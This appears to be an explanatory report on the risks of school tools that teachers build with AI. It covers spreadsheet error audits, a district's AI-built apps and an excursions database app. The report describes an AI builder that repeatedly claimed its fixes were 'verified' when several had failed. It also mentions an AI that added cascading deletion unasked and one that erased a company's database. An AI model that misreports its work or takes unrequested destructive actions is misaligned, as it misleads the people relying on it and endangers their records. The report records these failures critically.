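# Risks of AI-written school tools built by people who do not program

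## What are teachers building with AI, and what can fail?

Vibe coding means making software by describing it in plain language to an AI system, which writes the code. The user reads little or none of that code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in 2025, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Professional programmers also work this way, but the method matters more to people who could not make software before, including many teachers. A teacher with no programming background can now describe a seating planner or a mark calculator, have it within a day, and use it in class.

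A tool that a teacher builds with AI can look finished and still be wrong or unsafe. There appears to be no audit of teacher-built tools as a group, so anyone estimating how often they fail has to rely on related evidence: error counts in spreadsheets, research on people who program without training, security scans of AI-built web apps, and a few documented school cases.

### From a prompt to a published link

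A teacher starts by typing a request for a tool. Learning in Hand's *Vibe Coding*, a guide for teachers, recommends specifying the colours, the layout, the audience and what the tool must do. The AI system writes the code, and some products, such as the Canvas mode of Google's Gemini, show a working preview beside it. The teacher tries the tool and describes any problem, such as a timer that does not reset, in the next request. If an error message appears, the teacher can paste a screenshot of it back to the AI, as Donnie Piercey, Kentucky's 2021 Teacher of the Year, suggests in the podcast episode described in Poddtoppen's *vibe coding for teachers no coding skills needed*.

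Publishing a tool takes little extra work. The simplest product is a single HTML file, a web page with its code inside, which the teacher can post on Google Sites. App-building platforms such as Lovable and Replit write a fuller app from the teacher's description, put it online, and provide a link for the class.

AI produces a first version quickly, but correcting it takes longer. In *From Idea to Classroom in Days*, Taveter and Lepp (2026), of the University of Tartu's computer science institute, describe using Lovable to build a tool that shows teachers how each student wrote a program. It took 207 prompts, including 31 for a feature that replays a student's work. One prompt could produce a lot of functionality, but testing it took more time and further prompts. They typically asked Lovable to fix one named thing and leave the calculations alone. This is a sensible precaution because an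 AI system that rewrites code to fix a button can also change something else, but a novice might not think to take it. *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (2026) compared trainee teachers, serving teachers and developers. It found that all three groups repeatedly framed the problem, developed and verified, but it was the developers who brought technical strategies for verification.

### The parts of a small web app

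A guessing game in a single file has only one part, the page. A tool that stores information, such as a homework tracker for one class, needs more parts.

The page the pupil sees consists of text, buttons, and code that runs in the pupil's browser. Anyone who has the link can read that code, so nothing in it is secret. Server code runs on a computer elsewhere and does the jobs that the page cannot safely do, such as checking whether a visitor may see a particular mark. The database stores the names, tasks and dates. The login establishes who the visitor is. Access control is the set of rules the server enforces on which records each user may see or change, and an app can have a working login without it.

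Hosting is the rented computer space that keeps the app and its data online, often under the teacher's personal account. Secret keys are long passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another. The tracker may need one to reach its database, and it needs another if it sends text to an AI model whose owner bills the teacher. If the AI system writes a key into the page, every visitor can read it.

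A teacher who tries out the tracker sees only the page. *Vibe Coding in K–12*, from the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of school technology leaders, says a tool may look functional even when its permissions are weak, its links are public or its credentials are written into the code.

### What the tools touch

How much can go wrong depends more on what a tool touches than on how complicated it is.

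Many tools use no student data, so they cannot leak it. Participants in the Learning in Hand session made a guessing game and a timer. In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Building with AI*, a podcast interview, a computer science teacher at South Portland High School in Maine describes helping colleagues make apps, including a science teacher's wave simulation that did not fully work at first. A simulation like that can still teach incorrect physics.

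Other tools hold information about one class. The Maine teacher spent an hour building an app that sorts students into groups after they rank the roles they would like. It stores only a name and a chosen emoji. Gradebooks and mark calculators also hold class information, with more at stake. Even a seating chart can hold something sensitive. The unsigned teacher's blog post *How a High School Teacher Built 5 Productivity Apps with Vibe Coding* describes one, built in a day, for a class in which some students must sit near the front because of their eyesight. The Tartu tool covers a whole course, where five teachers used it with 160 students enrolled, and it warns of possible copying. Taveter and Lepp say it flagged every known plagiarism case they tried, but they do not report how often it flagged honest students by mistake. They left the judgment to the teachers.

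Other tools hold shared records that several people besides the builder depend on. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes *SchoolTrips*, which a Romanian with no software background made to manage school excursions with her colleagues. The records can also concern staff. Jiang (2026) reports in *Can AI Take on the Grunt Work So Educators Can Focus* that Mike Ginestre, a superintendent in New York State, built a tool to sort the evidence he gathers when he observes teachers. Class tools can also become shared without anyone deciding that they should. CoSN tells of a teacher who made classroom tools with ChatGPT and began sharing them with colleagues, until a district technology leader pointed out that nobody had reviewed them. CoSN advises letting staff experiment freely with invented data and reviewing anything that involves real students.

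The AI-written tools in the last group also call an AI model when they run. Each time someone uses one, it sends text, sound or pictures to the model and displays whatever comes back. This means the output can be wrong even when the code is right, and the material leaves the school with every use. The best-documented example is LessonLens, a tool from a district in Washington State that comments on recordings of teachers' lessons.

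### Peninsula School District

The Peninsula school district, near Seattle, has about 9,000 students. *A District Expects to Save $200K From AI-Powered 'Vibe Coding'* (Klein, 2026), in Education Week, reports that its staff made LessonLens and other software with Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic. They built tools for accounting and human resources, adapted an open-source electronic signature program, and made an app to help the school board with long-term planning. The planning app took a few hours to make, and Kris Hagel, the district's chief information officer, estimates that a vendor would have charged $30,000 to $40,000 for it.

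Hagel expects vibe coding to save around $220,000 a year, perhaps much more. He told K-12 Dive that cancelled contracts could save up to $250,000 by the 2026-27 school year. The district pays $200 a month for each administrator's Claude Code subscription and about $600 a month for AI Studio, its private AI platform. Both savings figures are forecasts, and neither comes with an estimate of the hours that staff will spend building and maintaining the replacements.

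Peninsula is not evidence of what a lone teacher can do. Hagel is a former software developer, and several of his technology staff have computer science degrees or a deep background in the field. K-12 Dive notes that most of the administrators who build the apps have neither. James Cantonwine, who made LessonLens, is a former middle school science teacher who now directs research and assessment, and he works closely with Hagel and other colleagues who can code. In May 2026, Hagel said that a district still needed such expertise, and guessed that in six months it would not.

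The district also chose its first problems cautiously. The narrow apps that someone like Cantonwine can make use only public information. One searches the internet for scholarships, and another lets parents compare Peninsula's schools with similar ones. Neither uses personally identifiable information, which is data such as a name or ID number that identifies a student directly or in combination with other data. The district kept to this limit even though its agreements with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic require those companies to strip such information from what AI Studio sends them. LessonLens is a harder case because lesson recordings usually contain pupils' voices and may show their faces.

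### Three teachers and a maths game

*A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* describes an eight-week online workshop that Song, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran, in which outside help was just as prominent. Three teachers from rural East Tennessee (a librarian, an English teacher, and a sixth-grade teacher of history and computer science) used Google AI Studio to make *Math Mysteries*, a story-based game for middle school mathematics, and entered it in a national competition. Four university faculty members mentored them, including a computer scientist with 22 years' experience.

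The researchers coded 553 interactions from the recorded sessions. Mentors accounted for 333 of them (60.2%), mostly by explaining things, demonstrating the technology and making suggestions. During these sessions, teachers rarely reviewed what the AI had produced (12 interactions, 2.2%) or wrote prompts (7 interactions). They probably did more of both over the whole project, because they also worked on the game between sessions, when nobody was recording. Song and colleagues studied how the teachers designed the game and what they learned about AI, but not whether the game's mathematics was correct.

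### How many teachers do this?

Nobody seems to have counted how many teachers build apps with AI. The large surveys measure whether teachers use AI, but don't separate those who ask a chatbot for a worksheet from those who have it write an app.

*More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms* (Langreo, 2026) reports that 61% of teachers used AI in their work in 2025, up from 34% in 2023. An NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers also found that more than 60% used AI, most often for classroom materials (California School Boards Association, *Survey details use and opinions of AI among educators*). In a poll of 11,500 educators by TPT, an online marketplace for schools, the figure was 80%, made up of 58% who use AI regularly or occasionally and 22% who have tried it once or twice (THE Journal, *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom*, 2026). Among administrators, the most common operational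 use of AI was communications (Langreo, *Nearly 1 in 3 District and School Leaders Skip AI for Operations*, 2026).

Everyone who vibe codes uses AI, so these percentages only put an upper limit on the share of teachers who build tools. *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* judged that, of the apps made by its 28 trainee and serving teachers, 13 replaced something teachers already did, 14 improved on it, and one changed the practice itself. Teachers in that small sample were mostly making new versions of familiar things.

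### Four kinds of failure

A wrong result is an output that differs from what the builder intended or what the school's rules require. *A Homegrown AI Coach Critiques Teachers on Their Lessons* (Klein, 2026) describes one from LessonLens. A teacher uploaded a sound recording of her lesson instead of a video, and the tool advised her to stand closer to students or move about the room more. She had already done so, but the tool had no video to judge by. This was a hidden error, a fault that produces no warning and leaves the tool looking as if it works. The teacher could catch it because she had been in the room. Cantonwine also worries that he does not know how LessonLens would respond to a lesson that goes badly, since its users so far have mostly been strong teachers.

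Data is exposed when people outside the intended group can reach it, even if no one has yet. Torrey Trust, a professor of learning technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Klein that AI appears to introduce more security flaws than human programmers do. She urged particular care with health information and the individual plans that schools write for students with disabilities.

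Data can also be lost if it is deleted or overwritten and no usable copy exists. Klein cites an AI coding assistant that erased a software company's database. A school could lose records less noticeably, when the teacher whose account hosts the tool changes jobs.

Unlawful disclosure happens when a school passes student information to a company or person not legally allowed to have it, or does so without the safeguards the law requires. It can happen even when a tool works as planned. One person the Maine teacher was helping wanted an app where staff would enter all the student information, and the teacher talked them out of putting it in a service they did not own. Unlawful disclosure can also happen before a tool exists, if a builder pastes a real class list into the chat to show the AI what the data looks like.

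### Why the rates do not compare

Fault rates differ greatly depending on whether researchers count faults per formula, per app or per student. Suppose each formula in a gradebook has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a gradebook with *n* formulas has at least one wrong formula with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 18% for 20 formulas and 63% for 100, so a 1% fault rate per formula can mean that most large gradebooks are faulty. Real errors are often not independent. For example, a teacher who copies one bad formula down a column of 30 pupils makes one mistake but produces 30 wrong cells. In such cases the calculation overstates the share of faulty gradebooks.

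Neither number measures how many students are affected. A wrong weighting for the final exam can change every mark in the class, while a rounding error may affect only two students on a grade boundary.

The share of apps that expose data can also differ widely from the share of records exposed. In a hypothetical set of 100 school apps, 99 hold the records of 25 pupils each and one holds the records of 9,000. If exactly one app leaves its database open, the rate per app is 1%. About 0.2% of the records are exposed if that app is one of the 99 class tools, and about 78% if it is the large one.

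## How often do spreadsheets made by non-programmers contain errors?

Spreadsheets are the best long-run evidence on software that non-programmers write for themselves. A spreadsheet is a program because someone writes rules (the formulas), the computer applies them to data, and other people act on the output. Grossman, Mehrotra and Özlük (2007), in *Lessons from Mission-Critical Spreadsheets*, class it as a programming language and development environment. Few people are trained to write one. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 managers and analysts. Most had learned spreadsheets at the office or from a manual, and none remembered any recent formal training in Excel. Auditors have been counting the mistakes in spreadsheets since the 1980s, long before vibe coding. Many teachers also keep their marks in a spreadsheet, so some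 of this evidence applies directly to schools.

### The audits Panko collected

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has gathered field audits, which are inspections of spreadsheets that organisations already use. Davies and Ikin inspected 19 spreadsheets from ten organisations. Cragg and King spent about two hours on each of 20 company spreadsheets. Butler, who worked for the British tax authority, checked the tax returns of small businesses. At the telephone company NYNEX, Hicks had a team of three check one large budgeting spreadsheet, and Lukasik rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modelling language. Clermont and colleagues ran their own software on three large workbooks from one industrial firm. The accountancy firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG did commercial audits, and Lawrence and Lee reported on audits of 30 project-financing models.

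The counts below come from *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) and *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008).

| Auditor | Year | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What the auditor counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin | 1987 | 19 | 21% | "serious" errors |
| Butler | 1992 | 273 | 11% | errors that led to extra tax |
| Cragg and King | 1993 | 20 | 25% | not defined |
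| Hicks | 1995 | 1 | 100% | any wrong cell |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 1997 | 23 | 91% | results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 1997 | 22 | 91% | "major" errors |
| Lukasik | 1998 | 2 | 100% | any wrong cell |
| Butler | 2000 | 7 | 86% | errors that led to extra tax |
| Clermont and colleagues | 2002 | 3 | 100% | irregularities the developer accepted as errors |
| Lawrence and Lee | 2004 | 30 | 100% | "issues" raised with the developer |

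The share of spreadsheets found to contain errors depends on which audits in this table are counted. In 2000, Panko reported errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets overall, but in 91% of the 54 that auditors had examined from 1997 on. He preferred the 91% figure because most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) left out the three oldest audits and reported errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. Pooling all ten audits gives a share of about 30%.

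People often repeat that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors, and often add that the average cell error rate is 5.2%. Powell and colleagues questioned both figures. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most said little or nothing about what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for it. The 5.2% is even weaker. It comes from 43 spreadsheets, 30 of which are Lawrence and Lee's project finance models. The 6.9% error rate for those models is the share of distinct formulas that the auditors queried in a first version, and developers then revised the models six times on average before they were complete. The other 13 spreadsheets have an average error rate of about 1.3%.

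### The Dartmouth audits

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), of Dartmouth College's business school, then ran the kind of audit they had found missing. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* set out an eleven-step procedure and applied it to 50 finished spreadsheets from many kinds of organisation. The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with about ten hours of training. They first ran two commercial programs. One rated the workbook for risk. The other mapped each sheet to show which cells held labels, numbers, original formulas and copied formulas, so that cells that broke the pattern stood out. The auditors then followed up what the programs had flagged, read every remaining formula, and changed inputs to see how the results changed.

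Of the 50 spreadsheets, 47 contained errors. There were 483 separate errors. Because people copy formulas, these affected 4,855 cells, about ten per error. That is 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas. The typical faulty spreadsheet had seven separate errors, and the worst had 65.

The 1.79% rate may be too high, because 2,111 of the 4,855 cells were cases of hard-coding, where someone types a number into a formula instead of pointing to the cell that holds it. Such a formula may well give the right answer until the number changes. Without these cells the rate is about 1.0%, and the Dartmouth researchers later gave a range of 0.8% to 1.8%, depending on the definition. The rate may also be too low, because the auditors had no access to the people who built the spreadsheets and sometimes passed a suspicious formula when they could not be sure it was wrong. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors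 by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), which Panko co-wrote, adds that an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet may have been too little to find the mistakes that software cannot catch. That seems fair, since the automatic tests in the mapping program missed 64% of the wrong cells that the auditors identified.

None of this showed whether the errors mattered. To find out, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, studied 25 spreadsheets, each supplied by a different volunteer from two consulting companies, a financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently, then went through every suspicious item with the person who had built it. Where both sides agreed on an error, the researchers corrected it and recorded how much the value of the most important affected cell changed.

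Of the 25 spreadsheets audited, 16 (64%) contained an error and 11 (44%) contained one that changed a number. The audits raised 381 issues, and 117 of them turned out to be errors. Of these, 47 changed nothing, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but the right cell happened to hold the same value. The other 70 changed a result, usually by less than 10%. The largest changed a figure by over $100 million, but the researchers did not trace whether anyone lost that money.

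The quality of a spreadsheet had little to do with what was at stake. One of the best was a staffing rota for a medical practice, where a mistake would have put someone on two adjacent shifts. Some of the most error-prone spreadsheets calculated tax liabilities in the billions for a large financial firm.

### Error rates when the right answer is known

Auditors can miss errors, but researchers can find every error in a laboratory experiment because they have people build a spreadsheet for a word problem with a known solution. Across the experiments that Panko listed in 2000, 51% of 1,170 spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. Panko and a colleague found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates, business students new to spreadsheets and business students with at least 250 hours of practice. In one experiment, 86% of students working alone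 produced a faulty spreadsheet, compared with 27% of groups of three.

In 14 such studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. Panko argues that this is not unusual, because people make mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of actions when they write, calculate or program. Even flipping a switch goes wrong about once in 200 tries. Four large collections of inspections of professional code found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines before correction. If he is right, careful people doing this kind of work will still make mistakes at about that rate, and only testing will reduce the number of errors.

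Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to spreadsheets in real use, because laboratory spreadsheets are small, built quickly by one person, and rarely used again. This is a serious objection for company finance. It applies less to a teacher's gradebook, which is also small and built by one person, often in an evening. However, the teacher will use the gradebook for months and has a chance to notice mistakes.

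### Why the published shares differ so much

The shares in the table range from 11% to 100%, and Caulkins and colleagues cite an average of 46% from a dozen earlier studies. Much of the spread comes from what each auditor counted as an error. Davies and Ikin found "major" errors in four of their 19 spreadsheets, which gives the 21% in the table. But only five of the 19 had no flaws at all, so counting every flaw would have given 74%. Butler's 11% counts only errors that led a business to underpay tax, and leaves out those that led it to overpay.

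Auditors also miss errors, and the less time they spend, the more they miss. Cragg and King spent two hours on each spreadsheet and found errors in 25% of them, while the inspections behind Panko's 94% took several days each. People who inspect spreadsheets alone tend to find only about half of the errors.

Larger spreadsheets are also more likely to contain an error. Lawrence and Lee's models averaged 2,182 distinct formulas. At that size, even one mistake per thousand formulas would leave almost nine models in ten with at least one, so a share of 100% is little evidence of how careful the builders were. Large financial models of this kind make up more than a third of the 85 spreadsheets behind the 94% figure. Professional auditors also told Panko in interviews that only about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors, while KPMG's auditors reported "major" errors in 91%. Both reports can be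 honest, because people use "serious" and "major" loosely.

The 94% figure is therefore reasonable for large business spreadsheets under close inspection, but it is a poor guide to how often a teacher's gradebook with a dozen formulas contains errors.

### Audits since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the Dartmouth work on a comparable scale since 2020, and several recent publications reuse older figures. A news item, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), presents the number as the result of a new review. That review, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), surveys the literature on preventing and finding errors and cites the 94% from earlier work. *How to review a spreadsheet* (Tennent and Partington, 2024), a webinar for the accountants' institute ICAEW, still relies on Panko for the claim that as many as 90% of spreadsheets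 contain a mistake.

*Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022) reports a newer audit of real spreadsheets, all from one organisation. Auditing software found 281 formulas with one condition nested inside another, and 24 of these, all in one model, had errors. The study's estimate that about 1,990 cells may contain undetected errors comes from applying Panko's cell error rate to the files, not from counting errors.

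Error rates were much higher in a user experiment, which measured them per risky operation rather than per cell. In *Kale* (2026), which introduces a spreadsheet system designed to prevent certain mistakes, participants who used the ordinary program Sheets made errors linked to four known risks in 30% to 83% of cases. The tasks contained those risks by design, so these rates show how easily particular operations go wrong, not how many finished spreadsheets contain errors.

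Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Because the list includes only failures, it can't show how often spreadsheets contain errors. It suggests that familiar mistakes still happen. Wrong formulas, mistyped data and faulty copying or sorting account for 71 of the 121 cases and appear in every period. Human error rates have probably not changed much either, but that is inferred from how people make mistakes, because nobody has measured them recently on a broad sample.

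### From one formula to a whole gradebook

The earlier calculation for a gradebook with a 1% fault rate per formula works for any rate *p*. If *n* is the number of distinct formulas, meaning the ones somebody had to work out, without their copies, and errors are independent, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Take a gradebook for 30 pupils with 12 distinct formulas: four category averages, a rule that drops the lowest quiz, a late penalty, a weighted total, a rounding rule, a letter grade, a count of missing work, a pass or fail flag and a class average. The chance of at least one wrong formula is

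- 11.4% if *p* is 1%
- 21.5% if *p* is 2%
- 46.0% if *p* is 5%.

The estimate counts each formula once because the teacher made only 12 separate decisions. Eleven of the formulas repeat for each pupil, so the sheet has 331 formula cells, and putting 331 into the equation with *p* at 1% would give a misleading 96%.

The Dartmouth rate of 1.79% is also the wrong value for *p*, because it is a share of all formula cells, copies included. The same audit gives a rough substitute. The median spreadsheet had between 105 and 193 distinct formulas, depending on which program counted them, and the median faulty spreadsheet had seven separate errors. Dividing errors by formulas gives an error rate of 4% to 7% per distinct formula, or about 2% to 4% if hard-coding is excluded. Dividing medians is crude, but the rate without hard-coding falls within Panko's range of 1% to 5%, which he reached from different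 evidence. This suggests that the upper half of his range is more realistic than 1% for a formula that nobody has tested.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because errors cluster by builder. The 25 Dartmouth spreadsheets contained 117 errors, an average of 4.7 each. If the errors had fallen at random on spreadsheets of equal size, fewer than one of the 25 would have had none, on average. Nine had none, including all five from one small consulting company, while two spreadsheets from another organisation had 66 errors between them. Spreadsheet size explains some of this variation, and the builders' skill and habits probably explain much of the rest.

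When errors cluster, using an average error rate in the equation overstates the share of faulty spreadsheets. If half of all builders never make a mistake and the other half get 4% of formulas wrong, the average rate is 2%. For spreadsheets of 100 formulas, the equation then predicts that 87% are faulty, but the true share is 49%. For the 12-formula gradebook, it predicts 21.5% and the true share is 19.4%, so clustering matters less for small tools.

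Errors also cluster within one builder's work. A teacher who misunderstands the school's policy on late work may get the penalty, the category average and the missing-work count wrong together. A simple sum is also less likely to go wrong than a nested condition. Finally, the equation doesn't account for missing formulas. If the teacher forgets that excused work should not count, there may be no faulty cell to find.

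### Errors that change a result

An error can sit in a spreadsheet for years without affecting its results. Poon and colleagues use standard software terms to distinguish a person's mistake, the fault it leaves in the formula, and the failure, which is a visibly wrong output. In their example, a salesperson earns 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% below that, but the formula tests for "more than" $1,500. This fault causes a failure only when someone sells exactly $1,500 worth. A teacher who makes the same slip with a pass mark of 60 will wrongly fail only the pupils who score exactly 60.

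A harmless error can become harmful when the numbers change. For example, if a formula uses the maximum score from the wrong test, the marks will be correct while both tests are out of 50, but wrong if one of them is out of 40 the next year. Thorne and Collins describe an error in a design spreadsheet for an Edinburgh children's hospital that went unnoticed for eight years, until the finished building was found to be unsafe to open and needed £16 million of remedial work.

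Thorne and Collins conclude that the worst spreadsheet failures usually stand out for the decisions that relied on the spreadsheet, and seldom for the size of the error. Several involved education or assessment. In 2026, one shifted row in the file used to allocate education funding gave Sutter County, California, roughly $105 million instead of the $25 million it was owed. The county noticed the overpayment and returned it. In 2023, a badly built scoring workbook combined interview marks incorrectly and rated every trainee anaesthetist in Wales "unappointable". In an earlier, smaller case, which Powell and colleagues take from the same archive, a school lost £30,000 because someone had entered numbers as text and the budget came out too low.

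Some managers think human review is enough protection against spreadsheet errors. All but one of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had come across such errors, and most could recall one that had led to a loss or a bad decision, but only 25 of 44 were strongly concerned about the consequences. Several trusted somebody to notice a gross error before acting on it, and some organisations used the spreadsheet as only one input to a decision. This was a convenience sample, and people may not admit their worst decisions. But relying on human review is reasonable when a manager weighs a forecast against other things she knows.

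Checking results against an independent estimate works less well for marks, because a teacher with 150 pupils cannot hold an estimate of each final grade, and a gradebook's output often goes straight onto a report card. Small errors also matter more in marks. Most of the errors found in the Dartmouth study that changed a number moved it by less than 10%, and some builders accepted a result that was close enough. That can be sensible in a budget, but a final mark that is 3% too low can turn a pass into a fail.

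### What carries over to AI-written tools

As with spreadsheets, a tool with more rules is more likely to contain an error, whether a person or an AI wrote the rules. A teacher who has not read the code does not know how many rules the tool has.

Mistakes about what the tool should do also carry over to AI-written tools. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical slips such as typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell. An AI system should make fewer mechanical slips, but if the teacher forgets to mention a grading rule, the system won't have that information and may guess.

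Panko's 1% to 5% range for *p* describes people writing formulas, so it cannot be assumed to hold for AI-written code. Separate evidence on AI-written code exists, and it gives different rates for different tasks. The pattern of errors is likely to differ too. Thorne and Collins expect AI to remove some small slips but to repeat its own errors consistently, so that a wrong formula is wrong everywhere. In ordinary code, one function usually calculates every pupil's mark, which rules out errors from copying a formula badly down a column but also means there is no correct row to compare with a wrong one.

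Some spreadsheet faults nearly disappear in web apps. A survey at an Australian mining company found that users had typed numbers over formulas in about 30% of spreadsheets. Web app users normally cannot do that, because the page lets them enter data but not change the calculation. However, the page also hides the calculation. Anyone can click on a spreadsheet cell and read its formula, and Dartmouth's auditors found some errors only by doing this. To check the calculation in a vibe-coded tool, its builder would have to read code.

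A spreadsheet can also do harm when all its calculations are correct. In 12 of Thorne and Collins's 121 cases, a file exposed hidden data, and reports of this kind have risen more clearly than any other. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a routine information request with a spreadsheet, and one of its tabs listed all 10,799 officers and civilian staff. A web page can leak data in much the same way if it sends a whole class's records to the browser but displays only one pupil's.

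## How often does AI-written software give wrong results?

As of December 2026, the best AI system gets about five in six functions right when it builds a small web app from a clear request of less than a page. This is the top score on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems). Product managers and engineers reviewed the requests before any AI system saw them, which doesn't happen with a teacher's own request. The fullest record of AI-written software in a school comes from two papers on *SchoolTrips*, the excursions app from Bucharest, in which the app's makers list the faults they found.

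### Building *SchoolTrips*

Cristina Mancas, who made the app, teaches pupils aged 6 to 11. She was used to apps made in Microsoft Access, a database program, and asked for one in that style. In a request of several hundred words, she specified, among other things, that a class has 10 to 27 pupils, that pupils must be born after 2013 and at least six years old when they enrol, and that only pupils in the class taking a trip can sign up for it. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a computer scientist who used to write her apps, added four technical instructions.

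According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, Google AI Studio produced the app in about seven minutes, and publishing it took three more. The accompanying summary listed all her rules as built in. Christian Mancas needed about four hours to write an Access version for comparison.

Much of the app worked. It blocked duplicate pupils, schools and classes, offered only eligible pupils for enrolment, and copied pupils correctly from one class to another. The on-screen Romanian was excellent. But Mancas and Mancas (2026) spent more than 24 working hours testing the app, and their paper, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, lists the 27 bugs they reported to the AI system.

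### Faults on the screen and faults in the records

Eleven of the 27 bugs were lists that appeared in no useful order. Others were similar annoyances, such as a column that users could not resize and a report that sent them back to the main menu when they closed it. The table of debtors listed every pupil who had signed up for a trip, with a status column to show who had not paid. It also left out birth dates, so pupils with the same name looked identical. Users can see faults like these, and the underlying records were correct.

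One display fault was worse because it made correct figures misleading. In two tables of totals, the app showed an internal ID number as the first column but gave it no heading. This shifted every heading one column to the left, so each value appeared under the next column's heading. Readers will notice a date under the heading for a destination, but they may not notice the mistake when neighbouring columns both contain numbers, and could read the cost per pupil as the number of participants.

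Other faults let false information into the records. The app limited birth years when a user picked a pupil's birth date from the pop-up calendar, but it accepted any typed date, even one in the future. This broke two rules in the request. The age column also kept its old value after a user changed a birth date, so a pupil's record could show an age that didn't match the birth date.

The app also accepted the same trip twice (same class, destination and day) and let the testers move one class's trip to the year 1. Both errors then appeared as ordinary lines in the financial report. The request did not forbid either error. The pair had deliberately left out the rule against duplicate trips to see whether the AI system would add it, and they thought the rule about years was too obvious to state.

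The most dangerous fault would have appeared only when someone deleted a record. Without being asked, Google AI Studio had set up the database with cascading deletion, so deleting one record also deletes every record that depends on it. Deleting a county would remove its towns, their schools and tourist sites, and then the classes, enrolments and trips, possibly hundreds of rows in seven other tables. Mancas and Mancas discovered this only when a later version of the app could export its database as a script, which they tried to run in other database programs. They report no loss of records. According to the AI system's next reply, the fix was in the function that writes the exported script, so it is unclear what the running app does when someone deletes a county.

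### Fixes that the AI reported as "verified"

Ten minutes after Mancas and Mancas sent their list, Google AI Studio returned a new version with the message that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". The headings now lined up, the lists were in order, and the app rejected duplicate trips. But several of the claims were false. The reports had no subtotals, Access could not open the backup file, and editing a query did not change the results. According to the message, the data would also stay correct however a user changed it, but the app still accepted a typed birth date in the future and gave the pupil's age as 0.

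The pair reported these faults, and the AI again replied that it had completed and verified every correction. The birth-date rule now worked, but copying selected cells from a report did not, though the AI had listed it as done. The Access backup still would not open, the app could not load one of its own new export files, and a helper script looked for a file under a different name from the one the app had just saved. A backup that will not open is a serious fault for a school because the owner may not find out until she needs it.

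The third reply contained the same assurance, which was nearly true. The AI system called its work verified all three times, whether or not the fixes worked, so the word did not help the builders decide what to check.

AI systems can test what they build, but they have been poor at finding defects. In *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people hand-checked 100 web apps made with Lovable, and then ten AI models tested the same apps. The best model, GPT-5.1, found about a third of the real defects, and only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real. Newer models may do better.

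Testing and correcting *SchoolTrips* took more than 56 hours. The first version took 24 of them, the next two rounds took 8 and 4, and a final check of the whole app, which found no new bugs, took 20. Google AI Studio worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes. Mancas and Mancas call the result the third version, although they describe a first build and three rounds of corrections.

They also call the app bug-free, but that claim rests on their own tests. Their procedure ends when the user is satisfied, and they acknowledge that a user may be satisfied because they have accepted the remaining bugs as features. Christian Mancas did only about a fifth of the work, but his share included the database, so a teacher working alone would probably have missed the cascading deletion. Some of the 56 hours were spent making a web page behave like Access, though, which has little to do with wrong results. The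 papers give no error rate because they cover only one app from one AI system.

### Whole apps from a clear request

Benchmarks measure how often AI-written software fails tests. In Vibe Code Bench, an AI system receives a non-technical description of an app, such as a habit tracker or a tool for reserving parking spaces. It has up to five hours to build the app and can try it out in a browser. A testing program then clicks through the finished app as a user would. In one test, it might create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out, checking the result at each step. An app's score is the share of tests it passes, and the benchmark score is the average across apps.

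On 3 December 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, at 83.5%, and 15 other systems scored above 75%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model behind *SchoolTrips*, scored 58.9% and spent under nine minutes on each app. The choice of model alone can therefore raise the failure rate from about one test in six to two in five.

These scores have risen fast. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that the best of 16 models scored 61.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 now scores 76.6%. The real improvement is larger than these scores show, because the grading has become stricter. In March an app passed a test if 90% of the steps worked, but since 23 November every step has had to work. When Vals AI re-graded existing apps under the new rule, scores fell across the board.

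The apps that the top five models built for Tran and colleagues passed about 56% of their tests on average, with nine or ten tests per app, but the failures were unevenly spread. Of these apps, 8.8% passed every test and 12.8% failed every one. If failures had been independent, fewer than 1% of apps would have been at either extreme. Some apps are broken from the login onwards, and nobody would adopt those, so an app that passes eight tests out of ten is a greater risk to a teacher.

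The share of apps that are completely right today is harder to estimate. At a pass rate of 83.5%, an app with ten tests would pass them all about one time in six if failures were independent. Failures cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

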